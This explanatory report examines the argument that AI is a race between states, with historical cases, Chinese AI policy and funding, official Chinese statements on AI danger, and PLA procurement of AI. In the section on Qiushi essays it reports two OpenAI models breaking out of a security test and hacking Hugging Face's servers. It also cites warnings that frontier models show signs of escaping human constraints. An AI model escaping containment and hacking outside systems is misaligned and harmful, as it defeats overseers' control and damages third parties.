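# Chinese and Russian state AI programmes and the argument that AI is a race between nations

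## What makes a competition between states a race

The argument from rivalry is that because rival states are building powerful artificial intelligence (AI), one's own state must spend more on AI and regulate it less. American politicians and technology companies make this argument mostly about China and less often about Russia. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, find the same language in statements by the vice president, the secretary of defense and senators of both parties. But people use "race" for several quite different situations, and a policy that suits one may be foolish in another.

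### The technology

Military AI is AI that armed forces use. Some of it steers drones or picks out targets, but much of it does routine work, such as sorting satellite pictures or planning fuel deliveries. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them and sell them to both businesses and armed forces. The two categories overlap because the same abilities can be put to different uses. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software, for example, can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. A government therefore cannot easily tell how much of a rival's AI industry serves its armed forces.

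Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using more data and computing power. Compute also spreads less easily than ideas. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson name extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, as a field where leaders have kept their lead for decades. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Governments therefore often use subsidies to build up their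 own side's compute and export controls (legal limits on selling goods abroad) to restrict the other side's.

### Arms races, races to be first and ordinary competition

An arms race is a build-up in which each state arms mainly in response to the other. Scharre adopts a stricter definition set out by the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979. Under this definition, two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, must each raise military spending abnormally fast, and do so because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25. A defence budget growing at 20 per cent a year doubles in under four years, compared with about sixteen at the normal rate.

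By that test Scharre found no AI arms race. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. Scharre grants that the figures are crude, because nobody can count AI the way one counts ships. The test also measures total spending, so it would miss two armies that remade themselves around AI within flat budgets.

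Spending alone does not show that two states are racing, because both may buy the same thing at the same time simply because it has become useful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes this parallel modernisation from reciprocal competition. To tell them apart, one would check whether one side's budget jumps after the other's and whether the money goes to weapons that counter the other's weapons. The distinction matters because arms races within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher probability of war.

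A race to be first has a finish line and a prize for whoever reaches it first. President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, describes such a race. People usually place the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or at the superintelligence that might soon follow it. Some writers think the first state to get there could dominate all the others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

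Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no finish line, because rivals copy each advance and a lead gives only a temporary edge. The exception they take most seriously is an AI that can improve itself, since its owner's advantage might compound, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. Evidence for a race to be first would therefore include leads that widen by themselves, and states that pour resources into one goal because they value first place far above second. A race also needs at least two competitors trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this view, along with the claim that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

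Ordinary economic competition has no finish line and usually no single winner. Companies compete for customers, and a country whose firms come second still earns money and gets to use the product. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success in this kind of competition. It warns that there are enough other statistics to support any story if they are chosen carefully. All three kinds of competition can happen at once, between the same two countries and even inside the same company.

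### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still end up arming against each other, because the steps one state takes for its own security tend to make others less secure, and they respond. Jervis (1978) gave the standard account of this process in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*.

Suppose that states A and B point missiles at each other, and that in each state an officer must approve every launch, which takes five minutes. Neither wants a war, but A fears a surprise attack and installs software that cuts the approval time to thirty seconds. B cannot see A's motives, only that A could now strike before B's officers could approve a launch, so B installs the same software. Neither state has gained an advantage over the other, both have spent money, and each now has only thirty seconds to notice if its radar has mistaken a flock of geese for an attack.

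Jervis analysed such cases with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the example, A would most like to automate alone, then for both to hold back, then for both to automate, and last to hold back alone. B ranks the outcomes in the same way. Both therefore automate, although both would prefer that neither did. In Jervis's analysis, cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting the other side brings little gain, when mutual restraint brings large benefits, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

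Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does, because a security dilemma can do harm without any surge in spending. But the political scientist Charles Glaser, whose *The Security Dilemma Revisited* reworks Jervis's theory, argues that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in reply. And if one state really does want to conquer the other, there is no misunderstanding for restraint to clear up.

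### The atomic bomb

The wartime atomic bomb project had a clear finish line, a working weapon, and nobody doubted the value of reaching it. The doubt was over whether Germany was really in the race. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces what the Americans and the British knew about the German programme and when they knew it.

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed, correctly, that German physicists had seen the same possibilities as the Americans, and his warning also served his aim of speeding up the American work. Around the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would require immense resources they could hardly spare, and continued their modest research into reactors.

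By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was referring to the race in the past tense. In November the scientific head of the Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory, but everyone else stayed. In August 1945 the United States used the bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

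The Manhattan Project began out of a reasonable fear of a German bomb, but it ran for about three years with no other competitor in the race. This was partly because Groves wanted certainty that there was no German bomb, and intelligence could not give him that until the Allies had overrun Germany. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares this case with the missile gap, argues that the scientists who pressed for the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. There is better evidence for how much the United States gained by being first. Its monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in August 1949.

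### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it put the first satellite into orbit. Late that year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and US Air Force intelligence forecast 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960. Greg Thielmann gives these figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and adds that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during this period. Senator John F. Kennedy meanwhile told the Senate that the country faced "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, published after he had won the presidency.

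Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study that the CIA published, blame the badly wrong forecasts on Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, false boasts by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and bias. In 1960 the US Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large threat, expected about 200. Another cause, according to Thielmann, was that readers mistook analysts' projections of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build for predictions of how many it would build.

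As with the German bomb, the hard part was proving a negative. Analysts had to check every place where missiles might be, which they could do only with the spy satellites that began returning pictures in August 1960. The official estimate for mid-1961 had been 50 to 100 launchers, according to a memorandum in the files of the State Department's Office of the Historian. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and held to about 50. Analysts still considered the Soviet Union a threat, and the same estimate counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

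The American build-up continued regardless. In December 1962 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it", according to a transcript on Arms Control Wonk (2014). By the time of McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers on land and 656 missile launchers on submarines. McNamara had by then come to think that each side's build-up forced the other to react, and that this drove the arms race.

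The ICBM build-up in 1960 was not a race by Wallace's definition, because only the United States was building in earnest and it was responding to a forecast. It became a race a few years later, when the Soviet Union was building up too. Arbel and Tokson fear that the same will happen with AI, as each government takes the other's spending as proof of a race. American analysts have also made the opposite error of underestimating a rival, as when they expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build its first atomic bomb.

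### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from rivalry runs as follows.

1. Rivals are building AI for military and strategic advantage. Its supporters cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin's remark in the same year that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
2. Rivals are close enough that slowing down would cost the lead. The four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's answer to it are evidence of this kind.
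3. Falling behind would do serious and lasting harm. Vice President Vance has warned that Americans who pause for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", the initials standing for the People's Republic of China. A calmer version rests on the industrial revolution. Scharre notes that China made roughly a third of the world's manufactures in 1790 and 6 per cent in 1900, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.
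4. Public money and light regulation keep the lead. Senator Ted Cruz, in a statement that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".
5. Rivals would not match restraint. If the United States slowed down, China would carry on.

Therefore one's own state must spend more and regulate less.

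The conclusion needs all five premises. If the rival is years behind, a state can slow down and still keep its lead. If the rival would match restraint, the two can negotiate the outcome both prefer, as A and B could have done. The fourth premise combines two claims, since a government could spend heavily and still regulate strictly. The second and third premises are also in some tension, because the faster rivals can copy each other, the closer they are, but the less a lead is worth.

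The main objection to the argument is that racing itself lowers safety, which can be true even if all of these premises are. Testing takes time, and a competitor who believes it is in a race will be tempted to skip some. If the other side skips as much, neither gains an advantage and both end up with systems they understand less well. This is called safety underinvestment, which means spending less time, money or computing power on preventing harm than the competitors would jointly prefer.

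Scharre illustrates the danger of haste with the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case shows what rushing can do but not whether rivalry makes armies rush. Rendall and colleagues fear a much worse outcome, in which states racing towards superintelligence lose control of it altogether and it hardly matters who was ahead.

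Specialists disagree about how much of the danger comes from the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks lie in rapid competition or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Defenders of racing argue that a less careful rival might otherwise win. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has gone further, saying that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of the people using it.

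## What the Chinese state wants from AI

Two documents that the Chinese government issued in 2025 and 2026 are a better guide to what it wants from AI now than the 2017 plan usually cited as evidence that China is racing. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued that plan in July 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. The plan contains ambitious language about leading the world, but it is as much about factories, hospitals and city management as about beating anyone.

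### The 2017 plan

The Chinese government's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It calls for China to build a "first-mover advantage", partly because of rivalry with the major developed countries, which were already adopting AI strategies to strengthen their own competitiveness and security.

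The plan has targets for three dates. A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

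The plan lists national defence among the uses of AI at each stage after 2020. It also calls for technology to flow both ways between civilian and military users, a policy known as military-civil fusion. Premise 1 is therefore right that China sought strategic advantage. The government also hoped that AI would help with an ageing population, environmental limits and slower growth, and expected it to help keep social order, partly by letting officials follow "group cognition and psychological changes" as they happened. Companies were to choose the technical approach, while the government planned, supported and regulated.

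The money targets are the easiest to check, and by the government's own figures China has met them early. In January 2026 the industry ministry estimated that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and already above the target for 2030. The total is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on which companies officials count as core, and AI subsidies give a firm that used to sell cameras or office software a strong reason to call itself an AI company.

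The technology targets are vaguer. China could claim to have met the 2020 target in fields such as image recognition, but when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Chinese companies offered nothing comparable. China has a better claim to have met the 2025 target. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an analysis for the news site Axios, reports that the Chinese company DJI has over 70 per cent of the global drone market and that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. Five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent AI models, come from Chinese firms.

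China has until 2030 to meet its target. VandeHei estimates that its best models are about half a year behind America's. The 2017 plan acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, and nine years later VandeHei still lists chips among its weaknesses.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council told every ministry and province to carry out "AI Plus", a policy of combining AI with other fields such as manufacturing and medicine. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it in full as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) sets out the policy's best-known targets, which are for the "penetration rate" of new smart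 devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

The official target is about how many people and firms use certain products. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 90 per cent largely by waiting for people to replace their phones, while its factories went on working much as before. VandeHei describes the target as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy, which would be a far bigger undertaking.

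The government has separate plans for manufacturing. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, also translated by CSET, commits officials to selecting 1,000 model enterprises, fostering two or three companies with global influence, and building a world-leading open-source ecosystem. AI Plus also emphasises open-source AI, according to CSET's summary. The Chinese government sees free models as a way to get AI into many firms quickly, including those that could never afford to train their own.

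The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. Five-year plans set priorities, which ministries and local governments use to develop their own programmes. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and computing power has its own chapter. AI News' *China's Five-Year Plan details the targets for AI deployment* lists commitments to high-performance AI chips, the software that runs on them, new model designs, and research into the underlying algorithms. The planners also want total research and development spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *15th Five Year Plan* (2026). That figure covers every field, including hydrogen and biotechnology, so it does not show how much China plans to spend on AI.

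Some of the ambitions are old. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* reports that the government expects AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as in the 2017 plan. The biggest change is the urgency about chips. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners began restricting China's access to advanced semiconductors. The emphasis on self-reliance is partly a response to those export controls, but it is only partial evidence of the reciprocal competition that marks an arms race, because China's ambitions in high technology go back decades. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS sums up the programme as self-reliance, diffusion "and a lot of hype", and doubts that betting so heavily on AI guarantees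 success.

### How the money moves

Public money reaches Chinese AI by several routes, and much of it never appears in a budget under the name of AI.

The central government pays for research through grants to universities and state laboratories, and it also buys shares in companies. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, the large state banks and other state investors. In January 2025 that fund helped create a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies.

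Provinces and cities invest mostly through guidance funds. A local government puts up part of the money, persuades state companies, banks and private investors to add the rest, and hires a manager to buy stakes in young companies, often on condition that they move to the area. AI Plus continues this approach. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* notes that the policy gives state capital a leading role and encourages "patient" private capital from investors who will wait years for a return.

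State banks also lend to AI companies. In January 2025, Bank of China promised to provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. Most of this is in loans, so the subsidy is only the interest the bank gives up by charging less than a private lender would.

Local governments also make computing cheaper. Some build data centres, and some give start-ups vouchers towards the cost of renting compute. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more power to do the same work than chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, so the discount partly compensates companies for buying Chinese ones.

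Estimates of the Chinese state's total spending on AI vary widely. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated that the government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including military research. Bank of America estimated that the government would supply about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of the country's capital spending on AI in 2025. Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that government venture funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

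The estimates differ partly because spending has grown, but mostly because they measure different things. Acharya and Arnold counted research, Bank of America counted buildings and equipment, and Beraja and colleagues counted share purchases over more than two decades. Support through guidance funds is also hard to measure. Suppose a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan and contributes 2 billion of it. Other investors add 3 billion, and after four years the manager has spent 4 billion, half of it on companies that really work on AI. The city's support for AI is then 10 billion yuan, 2 billion or less than 1 billion, depending on what one counts. If the shares later sell at a profit, the support will have cost the public nothing.

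Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, found that by early 2020 such funds, across all industries, had announced targets of 11 trillion yuan but raised less than half that amount. Quoting the announced targets can therefore make China's programme look larger than it is. A fair guess for state spending on AI in recent years is tens of billions of dollars a year if data centres and share purchases count, and much less for research alone.

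### Superintelligence or wide use

A government racing to be first would devote its compute to superintelligence. For years, many Western specialists were confident that China's government was not doing this, but *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a set of interviews with a dozen experts, finds them less certain now.

The common view is still that the Chinese government mainly wants AI in wide use, under its own control. VandeHei contrasts this with an American obsession with building the most powerful AI first, and traces it to problems at home. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people. Robots are an obvious answer to a shortage of workers. (They are a less obvious answer to youth unemployment, which stands at 19 per cent.)

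Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. He said China's political leaders, unlike Americans, do not fit every new result into a story about how near AGI is. Even so, he calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about".

In July 2026 Xi called for "encouraging open-source development" in a speech reported by the German broadcaster DW. This also seems to suggest that the Chinese government does not expect everything to depend on being first, since a government that did would be unlikely to urge its companies to give their work away. But companies that are behind have good reasons to release open-weight models anyway, because free models win users and make it harder for the leader to charge high prices, and they could stop releasing them once they were ahead.

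The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a think tank in Washington, argues against the common view that the Chinese party-state now regards artificial general intelligence (AGI) as attainable and necessary, and that observers miss this because the work is divided between the state and companies. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are then expected to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Jamestown quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

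In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors of a commitment to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Chinese lab leaders also talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The same writer has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

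Nearly all of this evidence shows what companies want rather than what the state wants. Chief executives in every country commonly tell investors that their products will change the world, and Wu does not speak for the Politburo. The best evidence about the state is that the new Five-Year Plan mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this a first for a consequential national policy document. The mention is ambiguous, though, because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any modern chatbot.

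Another difficulty is that China is short of chips, which would push it towards wide use of AI whatever its leaders wanted. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both constraints on the industry and government policy. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe an industry building around its limited compute. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by Thompson, says that Chinese researchers expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden leap in software. Qian suggests that each side imagines a future built from what it already has, which is robots and factories in China and chips in the United States.

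A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips would behave much like one that only wanted better factories. Both would spread cheap models, invest in robots and spend heavily on making their own chips. Observers could tell them apart only if China had chips to spare. The signs that it wanted superintelligence would then be a few national projects taking most of the new compute and the best models no longer being released to the public.

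On present evidence, the Chinese state is trying to become strong and rich through AI while depending less on the United States. That is enough to support premise 1 as it stands, but not the version American politicians tend to have in mind, in which China's government is racing to be first. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with the government's help, but nobody has produced good evidence that the government's policy depends on getting there first. As with the German bomb, outsiders cannot rule out a secret programme.

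What the Chinese state wants from AI also affects how dangerous a race would be. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He told Thompson that these firms see themselves as fast followers, and that they expect American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and hope to borrow the solutions.

### What Chinese officials say about danger

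The Chinese government has talked about the risks of AI for as long as it has promoted the technology. The 2017 plan called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects later statements, including one urging countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI is an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such statements.

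For most of 2026, officials worried more about what people might do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of them was a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen also wrote of "cognitive warfare against China". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, describes the government's nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart. Rogue AI seemed more manageable. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (Kuo, 2026) suggests that Beijing could simply switch it off, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible.

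When several American AI executives called for slower development in September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, compares these reactions with Xi's statement, on a visit to Washington later that month, that AI "must be kept under human control". The two positions are compatible, because the Chinese government can want control over AI and still suspect that an American proposal to slow down is meant to keep China behind.

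The strongest official language appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves so fast, usually by improving itself, that people cannot keep up. During such a period, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival.

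Qing Yuan does not say which models showed these signs. Likely candidates are two OpenAI models that broke out of a security test in July and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) had used the incident to argue that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, in a commentary on the *Qiushi* website titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong did not blame China, but faulted American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

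The warning about human survival is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the rest is about international rules, the needs of poorer countries and the harm done by "unilateral export controls". Qing Yuan wants red lines but also room for companies to experiment, and does not propose slowing down.

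Matt Sheehan nevertheless calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn what they may say and what they ought to think about. A Chinese official who talked about AI threatening human survival might have sounded like an American doomsayer before November, but can now quote the Party's own journal. The editors do not seem to regret the sentence, since Qiushi's website reprinted the passage word for word eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

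Unlike AI Plus, which is a cabinet instruction to every ministry and province, Qing Yuan's essay does not require anyone to act. The byline gives no office, and Party publications often use pen names, so outsiders cannot tell whose view it is. jacquesthibs notes that some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay also serves China's diplomacy by promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026.

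Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. Because countries distrust one another too much for a full agreement, Qing Yuan recommends that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust, but it would do little to stop an intelligence explosion.

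## How China's military is adopting AI

Premise 1, that rivals are building AI for military and strategic advantage, is easiest to defend for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its leaders say openly that they want AI to help them win wars, and its units publish thousands of notices listing what they want to buy. It is much harder to find out what the units have received and whether it works.

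### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military writers describe modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives a military modern vehicles and weapons, informatisation connects them through networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. For example, mechanisation gives a navy a ship that can fire a missile, and informatisation lets that ship receive a target's position from a satellite. With intelligentisation, software would identify the target in the satellite image and recommend which ship should fire.

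Intelligentised warfare is the PLA's name for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, sensing and command. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the shift to it, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). One Chinese general called the shift a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". But the PLA had not published official guidance on what intelligentised warfare involves when Bresnick wrote, and Bresnick considers the vagueness deliberate.

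Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, explain that the PLA hopes to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. If the PLA can stop enemy ships from communicating, for example, it need not sink every one. To fight this way, it must know which targets matter most and where they are, and it hopes AI will find them faster than its officers could.

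### From sensor to strike

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps. The PLA's published requests broadly show what it wants AI to do at each step, for example in an attack on an American destroyer east of Taiwan.

1. Find the ship. The sea is full of vessels, most of which broadcast their position for safety. Software that has learned the normal traffic can set aside the tankers and fishing boats and flag whatever does not fit. PLA units have asked for models of routine traffic, and also of tides, waves and fog.
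2. Fix its identity and position. A radar satellite sees through cloud but gives a coarse picture, a camera gives a sharp picture only in clear weather, and a radio receiver picks up the ship only when it transmits. Software combines these weak clues into one stronger identification.
3. Track it. The destroyer keeps moving after the satellite has passed, so software predicts its course and matches the next sighting to the last.
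4. Choose a weapon and a moment. Decision-support software compares the forces within range and suggests options to the commander. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.
5. Engage. The missile must tell the ship from the clutter around it, and the PLA has asked for technology to help with that.
6. Assess the damage. Software examines pictures from drones to judge whether a second strike is necessary.

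Probasco and colleagues found that most of the targeting requests concern the first three steps. AI is therefore mainly meant to save analysts time and attention by producing a list of targets in minutes rather than hours. But the list could be wrong. If the software mistakes a container ship for the destroyer at the second step, the later steps may be carried out correctly against the wrong ship.

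Submarines are hard to find because sound bends as it passes through layers of water with different temperatures and saltiness. The PLA wants AI to map these layers, learn the ocean's background noise, and then pick out the faint sound of a submarine. This matters because American submarines are quieter than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan.

### Firms and universities

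China's state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop this kind of technology, so the PLA also looks for it in the civilian economy. The policy of military-civil fusion has roots in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi has used it mainly to bring civilian technology and competition into the defence industry. Officials now use the term less in public, but their aims have not changed much.

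A PLA unit publishes a notice, companies and universities bid, and the unit later announces the winner. The first contract is often small. Companies want it mainly because those that do well may be invited to bid for contracts that are never published, which have less competition and better profits.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The state-owned companies still received the most money, about $243 million against $101 million for the companies reporting no state ownership, because their average contract was more than four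 times as large.

iFlytek Digital, the most successful of the newer suppliers, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and another for decision-support software. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which won 33, belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA. Harbin Engineering University, another of the seven, won a contract to develop a model that reorganises a swarm of underwater drones during a mission.

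Calling the companies that did not report any state ownership "private" would claim too much, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what each company said about itself, and Chinese companies can be very opaque. iFlytek Digital, for example, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, which helped build the government's surveillance systems. When iFlytek sold its shares in the subsidiary, iFlytek executives were among the new owners.

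The 2,090 contracts with a stated price came to $535.5 million over two years, only around a tenth of 1 per cent of China's military spending. This figure leaves out every secret contract, and those are probably the largest, so comparing it with Scharre's estimate of roughly 1 per cent for the Pentagon would understate the PLA's effort.

Military-civil fusion supports premise 1 by making nearly all of China's AI industry potentially useful to the PLA. The arrangement is less unusual than its name suggests, since the Pentagon also buys AI from private companies. The PLA may even be less open to start-ups than Western armed forces, which have set up special offices to attract them. Many PLA procurement notices require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes newer companies.

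### What the PLA has asked for

A contract notice names the winner but gives little detail about the product, so Probasco and colleagues turned to requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants and invites bids. They used keywords and a language model to identify more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, then used the model to translate them into English. The researchers read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese where a request concerned command, intelligence, communications or targeting.

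| Purpose | Examples of what units requested |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Software that predicts unrest and political tension from news and social media |
| Targeting | Recognition of camouflaged soldiers; tracking of satellites in orbit |
| Psychological operations | A library of faked video and audio; portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet |
| Intelligence | Rapid translation of Ukrainian documents; recognition of leaders' voices |
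| Surveillance | A security system with over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones |
| Communications and cyber | Jamming of satellite signals; decoys that lure hackers into revealing their methods |

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many specified delivery within three to six months. None was for a major weapon. The PLA seems to be trying many things cheaply to see what works, and it probably expects a good number to fail.

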